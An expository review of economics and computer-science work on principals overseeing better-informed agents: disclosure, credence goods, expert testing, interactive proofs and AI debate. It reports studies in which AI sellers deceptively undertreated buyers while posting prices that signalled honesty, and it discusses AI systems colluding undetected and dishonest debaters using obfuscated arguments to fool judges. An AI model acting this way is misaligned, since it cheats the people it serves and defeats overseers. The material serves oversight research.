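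Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied disclosure in a simple laboratory game between receivers and senders with private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback.

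So the senders didn't need to be unusually capable to predict receivers' mistakes. The finding about feedback is less encouraging than it sounds, because a principal gets feedback only if she eventually discovers what the agent withheld. A homeowner will notice a bad boiler in the first winter but may never learn that the installer didn't mention a better heating system.

A sceptical homeowner also has a problem if the installer might not have a report. If there is an even chance that he has none, she should rate a boiler at about 2.6 when he shows no report, and he can hide reports of 1 or 2. If the chance is only one in ten, she should rate it at about 1.7, and he can hide only reports of 1. She therefore benefits from knowing that he is well informed, because he then has less excuse for not showing a report. This is one of the few ways an agent's greater knowledge helps a principal who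 doesn't share his aims.

But, like the car buyer who had never heard of accident records, she can't be suspicious of a missing report if she doesn't know such reports exist. A more capable adviser will have more facts of this kind to withhold.

The agent may also be better at faking proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* shows that advisers inflate their claims when lying is possible but costly. As that cost falls, an adviser's documents become little more reliable than his unsupported word.

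Genuine evidence can be nearly useless if the adviser decides what evidence to create. Suppose only one boiler in five suits the homeowner's house, and she will buy a boiler if there is at least a 50 per cent chance that it suits. The installer arranges a test that passes every suitable boiler and a quarter of the unsuitable ones. Half of the boilers that pass are suitable, so she buys them. She buys 40 per cent of the boilers he offers, although only 20 per cent suit her, and on average she does no better than if she had never bought one. Like the agent who chose his own check in the two-outcome model, the installer only had to predict how she would interpret the result and make the test just convincing enough for her to buy.

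AISI proposes extending economic models of this kind of persuasion to AI systems known to be misaligned. It asks whether overseers could get more information from such a system, for instance by limiting the form of its messages. In the boiler example, the homeowner could protect herself by choosing the test, if she knew enough to choose a good one.

### When the principal can check only one thing

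An employer may have time to speak to only one of a job applicant's previous employers. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, ask how much the applicant's own claims should influence her. In their main example, his performance in each of two previous jobs is a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She wants to hire him only if the two numbers add up to at least 1, while he wants the job regardless and will say whatever helps him get it.

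If she ignores what he says, the best she can do is check one job and hire him if he scored at least ½. She is then wrong a quarter of the time. If she instead asks him to name a job in which he scored at least ⅔ and checks that one, she is wrong a sixth of the time. She still hires some people who did very well in one job and badly in the other, and rejects some who did fairly well in both. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule does better, even if she chooses what to check at random.

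The proof compares three applicants. One did well in both jobs and deserves to be hired, while the other two each did well in only one job and don't. Either of the weaker applicants can tell the same story as the strong one, and a single check can expose only one of them. The probabilities that the principal makes a mistake about each of the three must therefore add up to at least 1.

With two jobs, the best rule is never wrong more than a third of the time, whatever the distribution of applicants. If a share δ of applicants deserve to be hired, rejecting everyone is wrong δ of the time. The principal could instead ask each applicant to report both scores, check one at random and hire him if it matches his report. That rule is wrong at most (1 − δ)/2 of the time, and the smaller of δ and (1 − δ)/2 is never more than a third.

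These results assume an applicant who knows the rule and exploits it as well as anyone could, so making him better at predicting her would not raise these error rates. Glazer and Rubinstein also show that she doesn't have to commit to the best rule, because there is an equilibrium in which she wants to follow it after hearing him. The shop owner, by contrast, wanted to stop testing once her supplier behaved.

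### Learning everything from one check

Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, found that one check can sometimes reveal everything the agent knows. In their example, an applicant for a programming job has skill x in maths and skill y in coding. He wants the firm to think that the total, x + y, is as high as possible, and the interviewer can test only one skill.

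Suppose his skills are 0.6 in maths and 0.2 in coding. The interview has three steps.

1. The applicant reports what share of his total skill is in maths. The truth is 0.6/0.8, or 75 per cent.
2. The interviewer tests maths with a probability of 75 per cent, and otherwise tests coding.
3. She works out the other skill from the result. If he scores 0.6 in maths and this is three-quarters of the total, the total is 0.8 and his coding skill is 0.2.

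He gains nothing on average by lying. If he claims that half his skill is in maths, he is equally likely to face either test. The maths test makes his total look like 1.2 and the coding test makes it look like 0.4, which averages 0.8, the true figure. More generally, if he claims a share q, his average apparent total is

q(x/q) + (1 − q)(y/(1 − q)) = x + y.

If an applicant exaggerates a skill, the interviewer becomes more likely to test it, which exactly cancels the benefit. The method works for any number of skills, as long as the applicant cares only about their total. It is unusually well suited to a principal who knows little, because the interviewer doesn't need to know how skilled applicants usually are. She also has no reason to depart from the announced odds of testing each skill, since she expects to reach the same conclusion whichever one she tests.

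But the principal does have to know what the agent wants. With two skills, she can learn exactly which ones he has only if appearing to have both is worth no more to him than the combined value of appearing to have only the first and appearing to have only the second. The method fails if the job is worth nothing to him unless he appears to have both. She would then have to test coding every time to stop a pure mathematician from claiming both skills, and maths every time to stop a pure coder from doing the same.

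It also fails if he cares only about getting over a threshold. Suppose the firm hires anyone whose total appears to be at least 1. The applicant with a true total of 0.8 would get nothing by being honest, but by claiming an even split he has a 50 per cent chance of appearing to have 1.2 and getting the job. This is why Glazer and Rubinstein's employer can't avoid mistakes, although she faces almost the same problem. (An applicant who dislikes risk is easier to deal with, because lying turns a certain impression into a gamble.)

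Errors in the test can also be a problem. If the interviewer overestimates his coding by 0.05, and coding is a quarter of his total, she overestimates the total by 0.2. Carroll and Egorov report that she can still learn almost everything when the errors are small. But if an agent makes a hundred equally important claims and she checks one, any error in that check is multiplied by a hundred.

An agent who knows how she will interpret each result still can't gain by lying, because every claim gives the same average impression. But he can gain if he predicts which skill she will test. If he knew it would be maths, he could claim that maths was only 40 per cent of his total skill and appear to have a total of 1.5. She therefore has to choose the test using something he can't predict or influence, such as a coin toss, and he must not be able to cheat on the test.

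Making checking easier does not always improve information, either. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) studies a sender who addresses a large audience whose members each decide whether to verify what he tells them. When verification becomes easier, the sender's best response is to make his public information less precise. Economists usually expect the opposite with a single listener.

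### When a second adviser helps

A principal who can't check anything could ask a second expert. Carroll and Egorov cite a 2002 model by Marco Battaglini in which a listener can learn everything from several advisers through cheap talk alone.

Suppose the headteacher consults two IT managers who both know exactly how hard each job is and both want 0.1 more power than she does. She asks each for a figure and buys the lower of the two. If one tells the truth, the other can't get a stronger computer by exaggerating, so both being honest is an equilibrium. Her loss falls from 0.031 with one adviser to zero.

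But this equilibrium is fragile. Adding 0.1 never leaves either manager worse off, and if both do it, they both get exactly the computer they want. They don't need to discuss it first. Her loss is then 0.01, the same as if she had let one of them decide. If she starts subtracting 0.1 from their figures, they can add 0.2.

She is better protected if the second manager wants 0.1 less power than she does. Buying a computer that is 0.1 too strong would reduce the first manager's loss by 0.01 but increase the second's by 0.03, so the first couldn't offer the second enough to agree. The protection depends on the two biases being about equally strong. If one manager wanted 0.3 more power and the other 0.1 less, a deal to buy a computer that was 0.1 too strong would reduce their combined loss.

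She also needs a plan for when they disagree. If the first manager says 0.55 and the second says 0.5, she can't tell which of them is lying. She could buy a computer of 0.3, so that whichever manager lied does worse than by telling the truth. But that choice is also much worse for her, so this rule would hurt her if honest experts sometimes disagree.

Opposed advisers are especially useful to a naive principal when they can prove what they say. If a rival installer also had the reports, the homeowner who treated a missing report as average would learn every boiler's score, because the first installer would show her the good scores and the rival would show her the bad ones. She wouldn't need to infer anything from silence, so it wouldn't matter how well the installers could predict her inferences. But if both installers sold the same boiler, neither would show her the bad scores.

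Even opposed advisers can collude if they advise the headteacher on many questions. Suppose the two IT managers with equal and opposite biases advise her on two jobs. The first manager cares three times as much about one job, and the second cares three times as much about the other. They could agree to recommend a computer that is 0.05 too strong for the first job and one that is 0.05 too weak for the second. With the job he cares more about counted three times, each manager's total loss falls from 0.04 to 0.03. The headteacher sees them agree on both jobs, as they would if they were honest.

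More capable advisers would probably find more of these deals and be better at keeping them. AISI notes that AI systems may be able to make credible commitments to each other by sharing some of their code or reasoning, and may collude in ways people find hard to detect. It also asks what "independent" should mean when a safety proposal relies on independent AI models. Two copies of one model told to argue opposite sides may still share any aims they picked up in training.

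## Paying for expertise the buyer cannot judge

The headteacher took advice from her IT managers but bought the computers herself. A driver whose car won't start, by contrast, usually buys the repair from the garage that diagnoses the fault. Even if the car then starts, she can't tell whether it needed a new engine or only some oil. Economists call services like this credence goods, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. Other examples are medical treatment and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city.

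*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways an expert can cheat a buyer. A mechanic undertreats a driver if he adds oil when her car needs a new engine, overtreats her if he replaces the engine when the car needs only oil, and overcharges her if he adds oil but bills her for an engine. She notices only the undertreatment, because her car still doesn't start. Overtreatment wastes an engine, while overcharging only moves money from her to the mechanic, although drivers who fear it may put off repairs they need.

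Sellers seem to do all of this in practice. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Surgeons may operate less readily on people who can judge their advice, though doctors' families may also be healthier or warier of surgery. There is more direct evidence of a profit motive from Japan, where doctors often sell the drugs they prescribe. Toshiaki Iizuka found that differences in profit between drugs influenced which ones doctors prescribed, even after he controlled for patients' health.

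### Liability and equal mark-ups

Suppose a car is equally likely to have a minor or a major fault. A minor repair costs the mechanic 2 and fixes only a minor fault, while a major repair costs him 6 and fixes either. A working car is worth 10 to the driver. If the mechanic always did the right repair, his average cost would be 4, leaving a gain of 6 for them to share.

If nothing protects the driver, the mechanic does the minor repair every time and charges for a major one. This fixes the car half the time, so his service is worth only 5 to her, and the total gain falls from 6 to 3. If each could get 1.6 elsewhere, they would not trade, because she would pay at most 3.4 and he would need at least 3.6.

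One solution is liability, a rule that the mechanic must get the car working. He then charges the higher of his two prices whichever repair he does, so in effect the customer pays a flat price. He has no reason to do a major repair when a minor one would work, because it would cost him 4 more and earn him nothing extra. At a flat price of 8, he does the right repair and makes an average profit of 4, while she gains 2.

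Another solution is for her to verify which repair he did, for instance by asking for the old parts. He can then charge only for the work he did, but he will choose whichever repair earns him more. If she knows his costs, she can work out from his prices which repair he will choose.

| Price of minor and major repair | His profit on each | What he does | Driver's average gain | Mechanic's average profit |
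|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | 4 and 2 | Always the minor repair | −1 | 4 |
| 4 and 10 | 2 and 4 | Always the major repair | 0 | 4 |
| 6 and 10 | 4 and 4 | The repair she needs | 2 | 4 |

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that sellers will choose equal mark-ups without being required to. Buyers realize that unequal mark-ups give a seller reason to recommend the more profitable service, and a seller can charge most when his work is worth most. With competition, the mark-ups are smaller but still equal. Many garages charge the same hourly rate for every job, which may be an example.

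Equal mark-ups are fragile. The mechanic earns the same whether or not he cheats, and the model assumes that he is then honest. The driver also has to know his costs. Suppose he learns to do the minor repair for 1 and she doesn't find out. At prices of 6 and 10, he now earns 5 on the minor repair and 4 on the major one, so he always does the minor one, and she loses 1 on average instead of gaining 2. With liability and a flat price of 8, he would keep the saving and she would still gain 2.

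A different weakness of flat prices is that drivers with minor faults subsidise those with major ones. If a diagnosis is cheap (below 2 in this example), garages may specialise, with some offering only minor repairs at 2 and others charging 6 for any repair. Drivers try a cheap garage first, and those with major faults then pay for a second diagnosis elsewhere. The cheap garages diagnose honestly because they lose any customer they send away.

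### The laboratory test

In theory, liability and verification work equally well. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested this with 936 students in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), using the costs and values above. Groups of four sellers and four buyers played 16 rounds, and anyone who didn't trade in a round got 1.6. In some versions buyers could choose among the four sellers (competition), and in some they could recognise a seller they had dealt with before (reputation).

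| Protection | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment of major problems | Share of possible gains achieved | The same share with competition and reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% | 14% |
| Verification | 50% | 60% | 16% | 46% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% | 96% |
| Both | 82% | Impossible | 81% | 93% |

Verification alone did not help. Only about 4 per cent of the sellers' price pairs had equal mark-ups, and the most popular prices were 6 for a minor repair and 8 for a major one. Those prices look fair because an honest seller and his buyer would each gain 4 from a minor repair and 2 from a major one, but a seller earns more by always choosing the minor repair.

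Even when sellers chose equal mark-ups, they were not reliably honest. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller who gives the right treatment for a minor problem earns 2 while the buyer gains 6. If he overtreats her, he still earns 2 but she gains only 2. Sellers overtreated 38 per cent of minor problems at these prices, perhaps because they disliked earning less than their customers and could prevent this without losing any profit.

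Reputation alone made buyers more trusting and raised trade from 45 to 63 per cent, but undertreatment stayed at 56 per cent. A buyer with a minor problem can't discover that a seller would have undertreated a major one, so a bad seller can keep a good reputation for some time. Competition lowered prices and brought in more buyers, but without other protection it did not reduce undertreatment.

With no protection for buyers, 13 of the 48 sellers cheated in every round, and about as many gave the right treatment in every round. But buyers averaged only 1.00 per round, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out of the market.

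Liability worked in the experiment, but under ideal conditions, because sellers had no option to undertreat. They could not dispute liability in court or make a repair that failed a month later.

### AI systems as sellers

Erlei (2025, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*) ran a single-round version in which people bought from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model he had told to maximise the seller's earnings. With no protection, 66 per cent of buyers approached human sellers and 44 to 50 per cent approached the AI. Buyers were right to be warier of the AI, because it always gave the cheap treatment and charged the high price, while most human sellers did not. With liability, about 77 per cent of buyers approached either kind of seller.

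The most worrying result came from the version with verification. One AI seller, which had seen data on 300 earlier human choices, charged 4 and 8, while another without that data charged 4 and 7. The equal mark-ups at 4 and 8 attracted 67 per cent of buyers, as many as human sellers attracted and significantly more than the other AI seller did. Both AI sellers then gave every buyer the cheap treatment. Buyers apparently took equal mark-ups as a sign of honesty, as the theory says they should, but the AI did not favour honesty when both treatments were equally profitable.

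In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) put a later model, GPT-5.1, on both sides of the market for 16 rounds. When buyers had no protection, sellers given no goal, or told to maximise their own earnings, meant to undertreat 87 to 100 per cent of major problems. The students had undertreated 64 to 73 per cent under the same conditions. Sellers told to care only about fairness or about the combined payoff meant to undertreat 2 to 6 per cent. AI buyers did little to discipline the sellers, because they looked mainly for low prices.

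Both models are now old, and Erlei and Meub asked theirs to play a participant and find a strategy, which may have encouraged ruthless play. The results still suggest that an AI seller's instructions matter more than the usual market protections other than liability. Erlei also let human sellers delegate to an AI and choose its goal. When buyers could see the goal, sellers who chose the combined payoff outcompeted the selfish ones, and the market did better than one with only human sellers. The gain disappeared when the goals were hidden. In a real market, somebody would have to check that the AI was pursuing its stated goal.

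### Testing whether an expert knows anything

A buyer might instead test an expert before relying on him. A rain forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when he says 30 per cent, and likewise for every other percentage he gives. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed calibration as a test, and *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) recounts his result that a true expert never fails it.

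A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass the test too. If he knew that it rains on 30 per cent of days, he could pass by saying 30 per cent every day. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in the 1990s that he doesn't need to know even that, as long as he can use his own record and some randomness to choose his forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster has forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain on 50 days, and it rained on 20 of them, 5 more than expected at that rate. He has also forecast a 40 per cent chance on 50 other days, and it rained on 15 of them, 5 fewer than expected. Today he tosses a coin to decide which of the two forecasts to give.

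- If it rains, saying 30 would have made his record worse by 0.7 of a day, and saying 40 would have improved it by 0.6.
- If it stays dry, saying 30 would have improved his record by 0.3, and saying 40 would have made it worse by 0.4.

Whether or not it rains, his total error grows by only 0.05 of a day on average. With forecasts one percentage point apart instead of ten, the figure would be 0.005. He can always find a suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts, or a single forecast with no error so far, because it can't rain too rarely on days when he says 0 or too often on days when he says 100. His forecasts are of little use, though, because he might say 30 or 40 per cent when a storm is already overhead.

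A stricter test would not necessarily catch an ignorant forecaster. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that such a forecaster can pass any test that compares a finite run of forecasts with what happened and rarely fails a true expert. The proof treats the test as a game in which nature tries to make the forecaster fail.

1. Whatever odds nature chooses for the weather, a forecaster who knew them could pass with a probability of, say, 95 per cent by reporting them honestly.
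2. By a theorem of John von Neumann's, a player in such a game who can randomise does not need to know his opponent's strategy to secure the same result.
3. Some random way of forecasting therefore passes with a probability of 95 per cent whatever the weather does.

An ignorant forecaster can pass the test because the test is fair to experts. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) notes that every test that only compares the forecasts actually made with the outcomes has this weakness, including many standard statistical tests. As its title indicates, tests outside this class can do better.

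### Better ways to catch a charlatan

Testing several forecasters together helps if at least one of them is a real expert. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes a method by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart for checking each combination of forecasts separately. On days when one forecaster says 30 per cent and another says 60, it can't rain on both about 30 per cent and about 60 per cent of those days. A true expert always passes, and an ignorant forecaster tested beside him can pass only if the weather pattern belongs to a set that is small in a technical sense. The tester doesn't need to know in advance who the expert is, but this result doesn't protect her if all the forecasters are ignorant.

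Another approach, studied in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023), is to offer the forecaster a contract whose payoff depends on the outcome, and to judge him by whether he accepts. Suppose he must say "rain" or "dry" each day, and wins 1 if he is right and loses 2 if he is wrong. Someone who knows which days have a 90 per cent chance of rain and which have a 10 per cent chance makes 0.7 a day on average. Someone who guesses, and is right half the time, loses 0.5 a day on average and should refuse.

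An expert who knows that the chance of rain is always 50 per cent would refuse as well. If the principal makes the contract attractive to every expert, including him, Sandroni's problem returns, because an ignorant forecaster could then break even by randomising his forecasts. Wojciech Olszewski and Marcin Pęski showed in 2011 that there are often contracts that give the principal as much as she could have got by knowing whether the forecaster was an expert, even though she never finds out.

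Bets require the forecaster to have something to lose. If limited liability lets him win 1 but never pay 2 if he loses, he will accept the bet no matter how little he knows.

Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra (2009) relied on limits to computing power instead. Sandroni proved that a successful random strategy exists, but finding it may be very hard. Their test runs quickly, but an ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing it only if he can solve problems thought to be intractable. A weak tester benefits because running the test takes far less computation than cheating on it. However, it protects her only as long as the problems are also too hard for the agent, and a more capable agent may solve problems she thought were safe.

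### When nobody can judge the work

Most of these protections rely on somebody recognising something about the work.

| Protection | What somebody has to recognise |
|---|---|
| Liability | A court has to tell whether the remedy worked |
| Equal mark-ups | The buyer has to know which remedy she got and what each one costs the seller |
| Reputation | Buyers have to find out when a seller has cheated them |
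| Second opinion | Another expert has to be able to make the diagnosis |
| Forecasting tests and bets | The tester has to see what happened |

Liability performed best in the experiments and requires the least expertise. The driver and the court don't have to understand engines to see whether the car starts. But Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a poor repair may hold for a while, and that a long guarantee gives the owner less reason to look after the car. In medicine, a good treatment can fail, and a patient can't prove that he is still in pain. A more capable seller could also look for repairs that last just longer than the guarantee. Verification is harder for a buyer without expertise, who may not be able to tell an oil filter from an air filter when the mechanic hands her the old part.

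With some goods, the buyer can't observe even the result. Dulleck and colleagues mention tuna caught by methods that spare dolphins, which tastes the same as any other tuna. The buyer knows exactly what she wants but never learns whether she got it. Neither liability for results nor her own experience with the seller can help her, so someone would have to watch the fishing itself.

Even if nobody can judge the work, the buyer can remove some of the seller's reasons to cheat. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies so that a doctor earns nothing extra by prescribing more drugs. The driver could likewise pay one mechanic a fixed fee for a diagnosis and have another do the repair. The first mechanic then gains nothing by exaggerating, unless the two share the profit from unnecessary work, but he also has no reason to look carefully. This arrangement also does nothing about a mechanic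 who wants something other than money.

She can also rely on the seller's honesty. This helped to some degree in the experiments, but honesty varied widely between students and, among AI sellers, with their instructions. If she can't tell which kind of seller she has, she can assume the worst and pay only what the cheapest treatment is worth to her. In the example that is 5, for a repair that works half the time. This protects her as long as the worst repair leaves the car as it was. If a bad repair could make the brakes fail, it might be worth less than nothing to her, and no price would be low enough to protect her.

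## When the principal cannot compute the answer

The driver who couldn't judge her repair could at least see whether the car started, but some principals can't easily check even the result. Suppose a hospital manager has 30 night shifts to fill, two nurses available for each, and a list of rules about rest and experience. She can check any one rota against the rules in a minute, but there are about a billion possible rotas. If she asks a consultant what share of them obey the rules, she can't tell by looking at the answer whether it is right. Checking every rota herself would take about two thousand years.

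Economists have written little about a principal in this position. Computer scientists have studied her since 1985, when they introduced interactive proofs.

### Questioning a prover she does not trust

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover who may have unlimited power and may be lying. She then accepts or rejects his claim.

Suppose a wine merchant says that two bottles hold different wines, but his customer can't taste any difference. With her back to him, she tosses a coin to choose a bottle and pours a glass, then asks him which bottle it came from. If the wines differ and he can taste the difference, he is right every time. If they are the same, he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Ten right answers in a row can therefore make her almost certain that the wines differ, even though she can't taste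 the difference herself.

*Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) gives the usual definition, in which the verifier must accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no strategy may get a false claim accepted with probability above 1/3. She can make both errors as rare as she likes by repeating the questions.

This is the closest theory to a weak principal with a far stronger agent. It limits what the principal can compute, where economists usually limit only what she knows. Its guarantee also covers every answer the agent could give, including ones she would never have thought of. A finer palate would not help the merchant cheat, because there would be no difference to taste. He could cheat only by watching her pour, so she still has to control what he sees. (Some newer proofs, like Fortnow and Vohra's test for forecasters, are secure only against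 an agent with limited computing power.)

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that she can settle every problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take impractically long.

### Paying for the answer

An interactive proof can take many rounds of questions. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) shortens it by assuming that the prover wants money. The verifier, Arthur, pays the prover, Merlin, in a way that makes the true answer the most profitable one, so Arthur doesn't check the answer himself.

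The hospital manager can do the same. The consultant reports a share r. She then draws one rota at random, checks it, and sets x to 1 if it obeys the rules and 0 if it doesn't. She pays him

1 − (x − r)².

If the true share is p, his expected pay is

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

His report affects only the last term, so his expected payment is highest when he reports r = p. If the true share is 0.30, he expects to earn 0.79 by reporting it. The manager checks only one rota out of a billion and never finds out whether he was right.

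This kind of payment is called a proper scoring rule. Azar and Micali's version pays twice as much as this one. Azar and Micali show that a single message is enough for any problem of counting the solutions to a set of conditions, as long as each solution can be checked quickly. Under standard assumptions, a one-message proof without payment can't handle all of these problems.

The scheme's weakness is that the penalty for lying is too small. If the consultant reports 0.31 instead of 0.30, he loses only 0.01², or 0.0001, so anyone who offers him more than that can bribe him to report the higher figure. If his report is off by a single rota, he loses less than a billionth of a billionth, yet one rota could determine whether more than half of the rotas obey the rules.

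She could scale up the payments, but to outweigh a bribe of £1 for saying 0.31, she would have to multiply them by more than 10,000, which would bring his expected pay to over £7,900. Checking more rotas and paying him on their average would not help, because the lie would still reduce his expected pay by only 0.0001.

She could estimate the share herself to within about 0.01 by checking about 2,100 random rotas, so she needs the consultant only for greater precision than that, where the payment gives him the least reason to be accurate. If he also checks just 2,100 random rotas and reports the share he finds, he loses only 0.0001 on average, so he will do a full count only if he would accept less than that for the extra work. Azar and Micali avoid this problem by assuming that Merlin can compute anything without effort. An agent is therefore more reliable here if he finds the work easier,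 but less reliable if he has more to gain elsewhere.

Later researchers tried to widen the gap between the pay for a right answer and for a wrong one. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* keeps total pay between 0 and 1, so the verifier can't widen the gap just by paying more. A simple way to get a large gap is to return to an ordinary interactive proof, in which the verifier questions the prover, and pay 1 if she accepts. An honest prover then expects at least 2/3 and a liar at most 1/3. It would take a bribe of at least 1/3 to make lying worthwhile, but the prover can no longer prove the answer in a single message.

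### Computations that consult people

All of this requires a precisely specified problem. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a long legal contract written by an AI model. Whether each passage is right depends on human judgement, which nobody can write down as a formula. Computer scientists represent such a judge as an oracle, which answers questions but whose inner workings are hidden. Shamir's theorem doesn't carry over to computations that consult an oracle, and researchers have since proved that no interactive proof with a single prover can handle all of them efficiently. If the result depends on every oracle answer, the verifier has to check them all.

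Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the result is robust, meaning that it would stay the same if a small share of the answers changed. Suppose the verdict on a contract could change only if more than 5 per cent of the judgements about its clauses were wrong. A lying prover would have to misreport more than one judgement in twenty, and checking 60 at random would catch him at least 95 per cent of the time, whether the contract had a thousand clauses or a million. (The full method also has to make sure he asks the right questions.)

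One argument for robustness as a natural requirement is that people make mistakes, so a result that depends on every one of their answers isn't worth much. But robustness is the wrong requirement for some documents. If one malicious clause among 10,000 could ruin the client, checking 60 clauses at random would find it 0.6 per cent of the time, so the client needs somebody who will point to it.

### Debate

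In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI model decides which has won. They intended it mainly for training AI systems, with the winner getting the reward.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how debate might work for a large change to a computer program. One system writes the change and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a particular function gives the wrong result for a particular input. The writer traces through the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes only the step that uses an outside library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the program uses a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding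 the rest of the program.

The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation with about a million simple steps, each of which combines two earlier yes-or-no values. One debater, Adam, writes down the result of every step. The other, Ben, names one he thinks is wrong. The judge reads 20 binary digits to identify that step, then three more to check its result against its two inputs. Those 23 digits are enough because if Adam's final answer is wrong, there must be at least one wrong step for Ben to name.

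In the original theorem, a judge with limited time can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, even when the computation consults human judgement. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is right about the last small step. Chen and colleagues point out that debate also depends on the debaters having equal abilities and on one of them telling the truth. The original proposal justified this last assumption by supposing that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

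The assumption of equal ability matters in practice. *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* (Legal Futures) reports a study in which 20 AI systems judged legal cases. The stronger advocate won 58 to 71 per cent of the time on average, and 90 per cent in the most unequal contests. Developers can reduce this problem by having one model argue both sides.

### Flaws that nobody can find

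Real debaters don't have unlimited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose Adam claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number has factors, but no known method finds them in a reasonable time.

Adam divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains an actual factor. Ben knows that at least one of these statements is false, but not which. If he picks a range at random, Adam divides it into ten smaller ones and says the same of those. Ben will almost certainly end up disputing a true statement, and the judge will rule against him. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose in earlier experiments without anyone setting out to cause it.

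The judge can't solve the problem by siding with whoever doubts an argument, because then true arguments would lose too. Making both debaters more capable doesn't help either if their arguments get harder to check at the same rate.

In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem with doubly efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power and a dishonest one gains nothing from having vastly more. But somebody has to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, even though the judge checks very few of them. For the computer program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. Adam can't write such an argument for his prime number, because he would have to rule out every possible factor individually.

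### Putting odds on each step

Prover–estimator debate, the 2025 method, keeps the shorter arguments but no longer requires Ben to find the flaw. Adam, the prover, breaks his claim into smaller ones. Ben, the estimator, only says how likely each is to be true. Adam then picks one and says whether Ben's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

Suppose exactly one of Adam's ten ranges contains a factor, and neither debater knows which. Ben says that the number has no chance of being prime and that each statement about a range has a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Adam picks a statement and says that 90 per cent is too low, he gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. It is true nine times in ten, so he gains nothing on average, and he does no better by saying that 90 per cent is too high. Adam therefore can't profit from Ben's failure to find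 the flaw in the argument unless he can find it himself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a more general version of this. For any strategy Adam uses, Ben has a reply that keeps Adam from profiting much from false claims, and Ben can find it with a limited multiple of Adam's computing power. But that multiple includes a factor of 2^(3n), where n is the number of smaller claims. For ten smaller claims, this factor is about a billion, so Adam has to break each claim into very few parts.

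Ben can now make things harder for an honest Adam by casting a little doubt on everything. The theorem therefore guarantees Adam a reward only if he knows the answer to every smaller claim and his argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, so a lower ρ is better. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the earlier definition. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the argument that most of them do has a stability of 4. A chain of ten steps that all have to be right has a stability of 10.

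Adam's guaranteed reward for honesty is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate can move to a smaller claim. With d = 3, it is about 0.004 for the drug and 0.0001 for the chain, while the last round alone can be worth 1. As with the hospital manager, a small outside stake could outweigh a reward that size. Honest but unstable arguments will also lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tolerate this because they would rather reject a true argument than accept a false one.

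The table sets out what each method assumes.

| Method | Who argues | What the judge must do | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof | One prover with unlimited computing power | Ask questions and do short calculations | Somebody can specify the problem exactly |
| Single prover with human judgement | One prover | Spot-check some judgements | A few wrong judgements would not change the result |
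| Original debate | Two debaters with unlimited computing power | Judge one small step correctly | One debater is honest |
| Doubly efficient debate | An honest debater with realistic limits, against any opponent | Judge a few small steps correctly | The debaters can write out the whole argument |
| Prover–estimator debate | A prover, and an estimator with more computing power | Judge one small step correctly | The prover knows every smaller answer, and the argument is stable |

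The theorems about debate all assume that the judge gets the last step right and that the debaters play well. They don't show that training will produce such debaters.

### Experiments with people as judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI model argues for an answer that may be wrong and the judge can question the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as that judge.

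Results for debate were mixed before 2025. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, but it did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone when she had the same information as the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training models to win debates made their judge 4 percentage points more accurate, while training them as consultants did not help.

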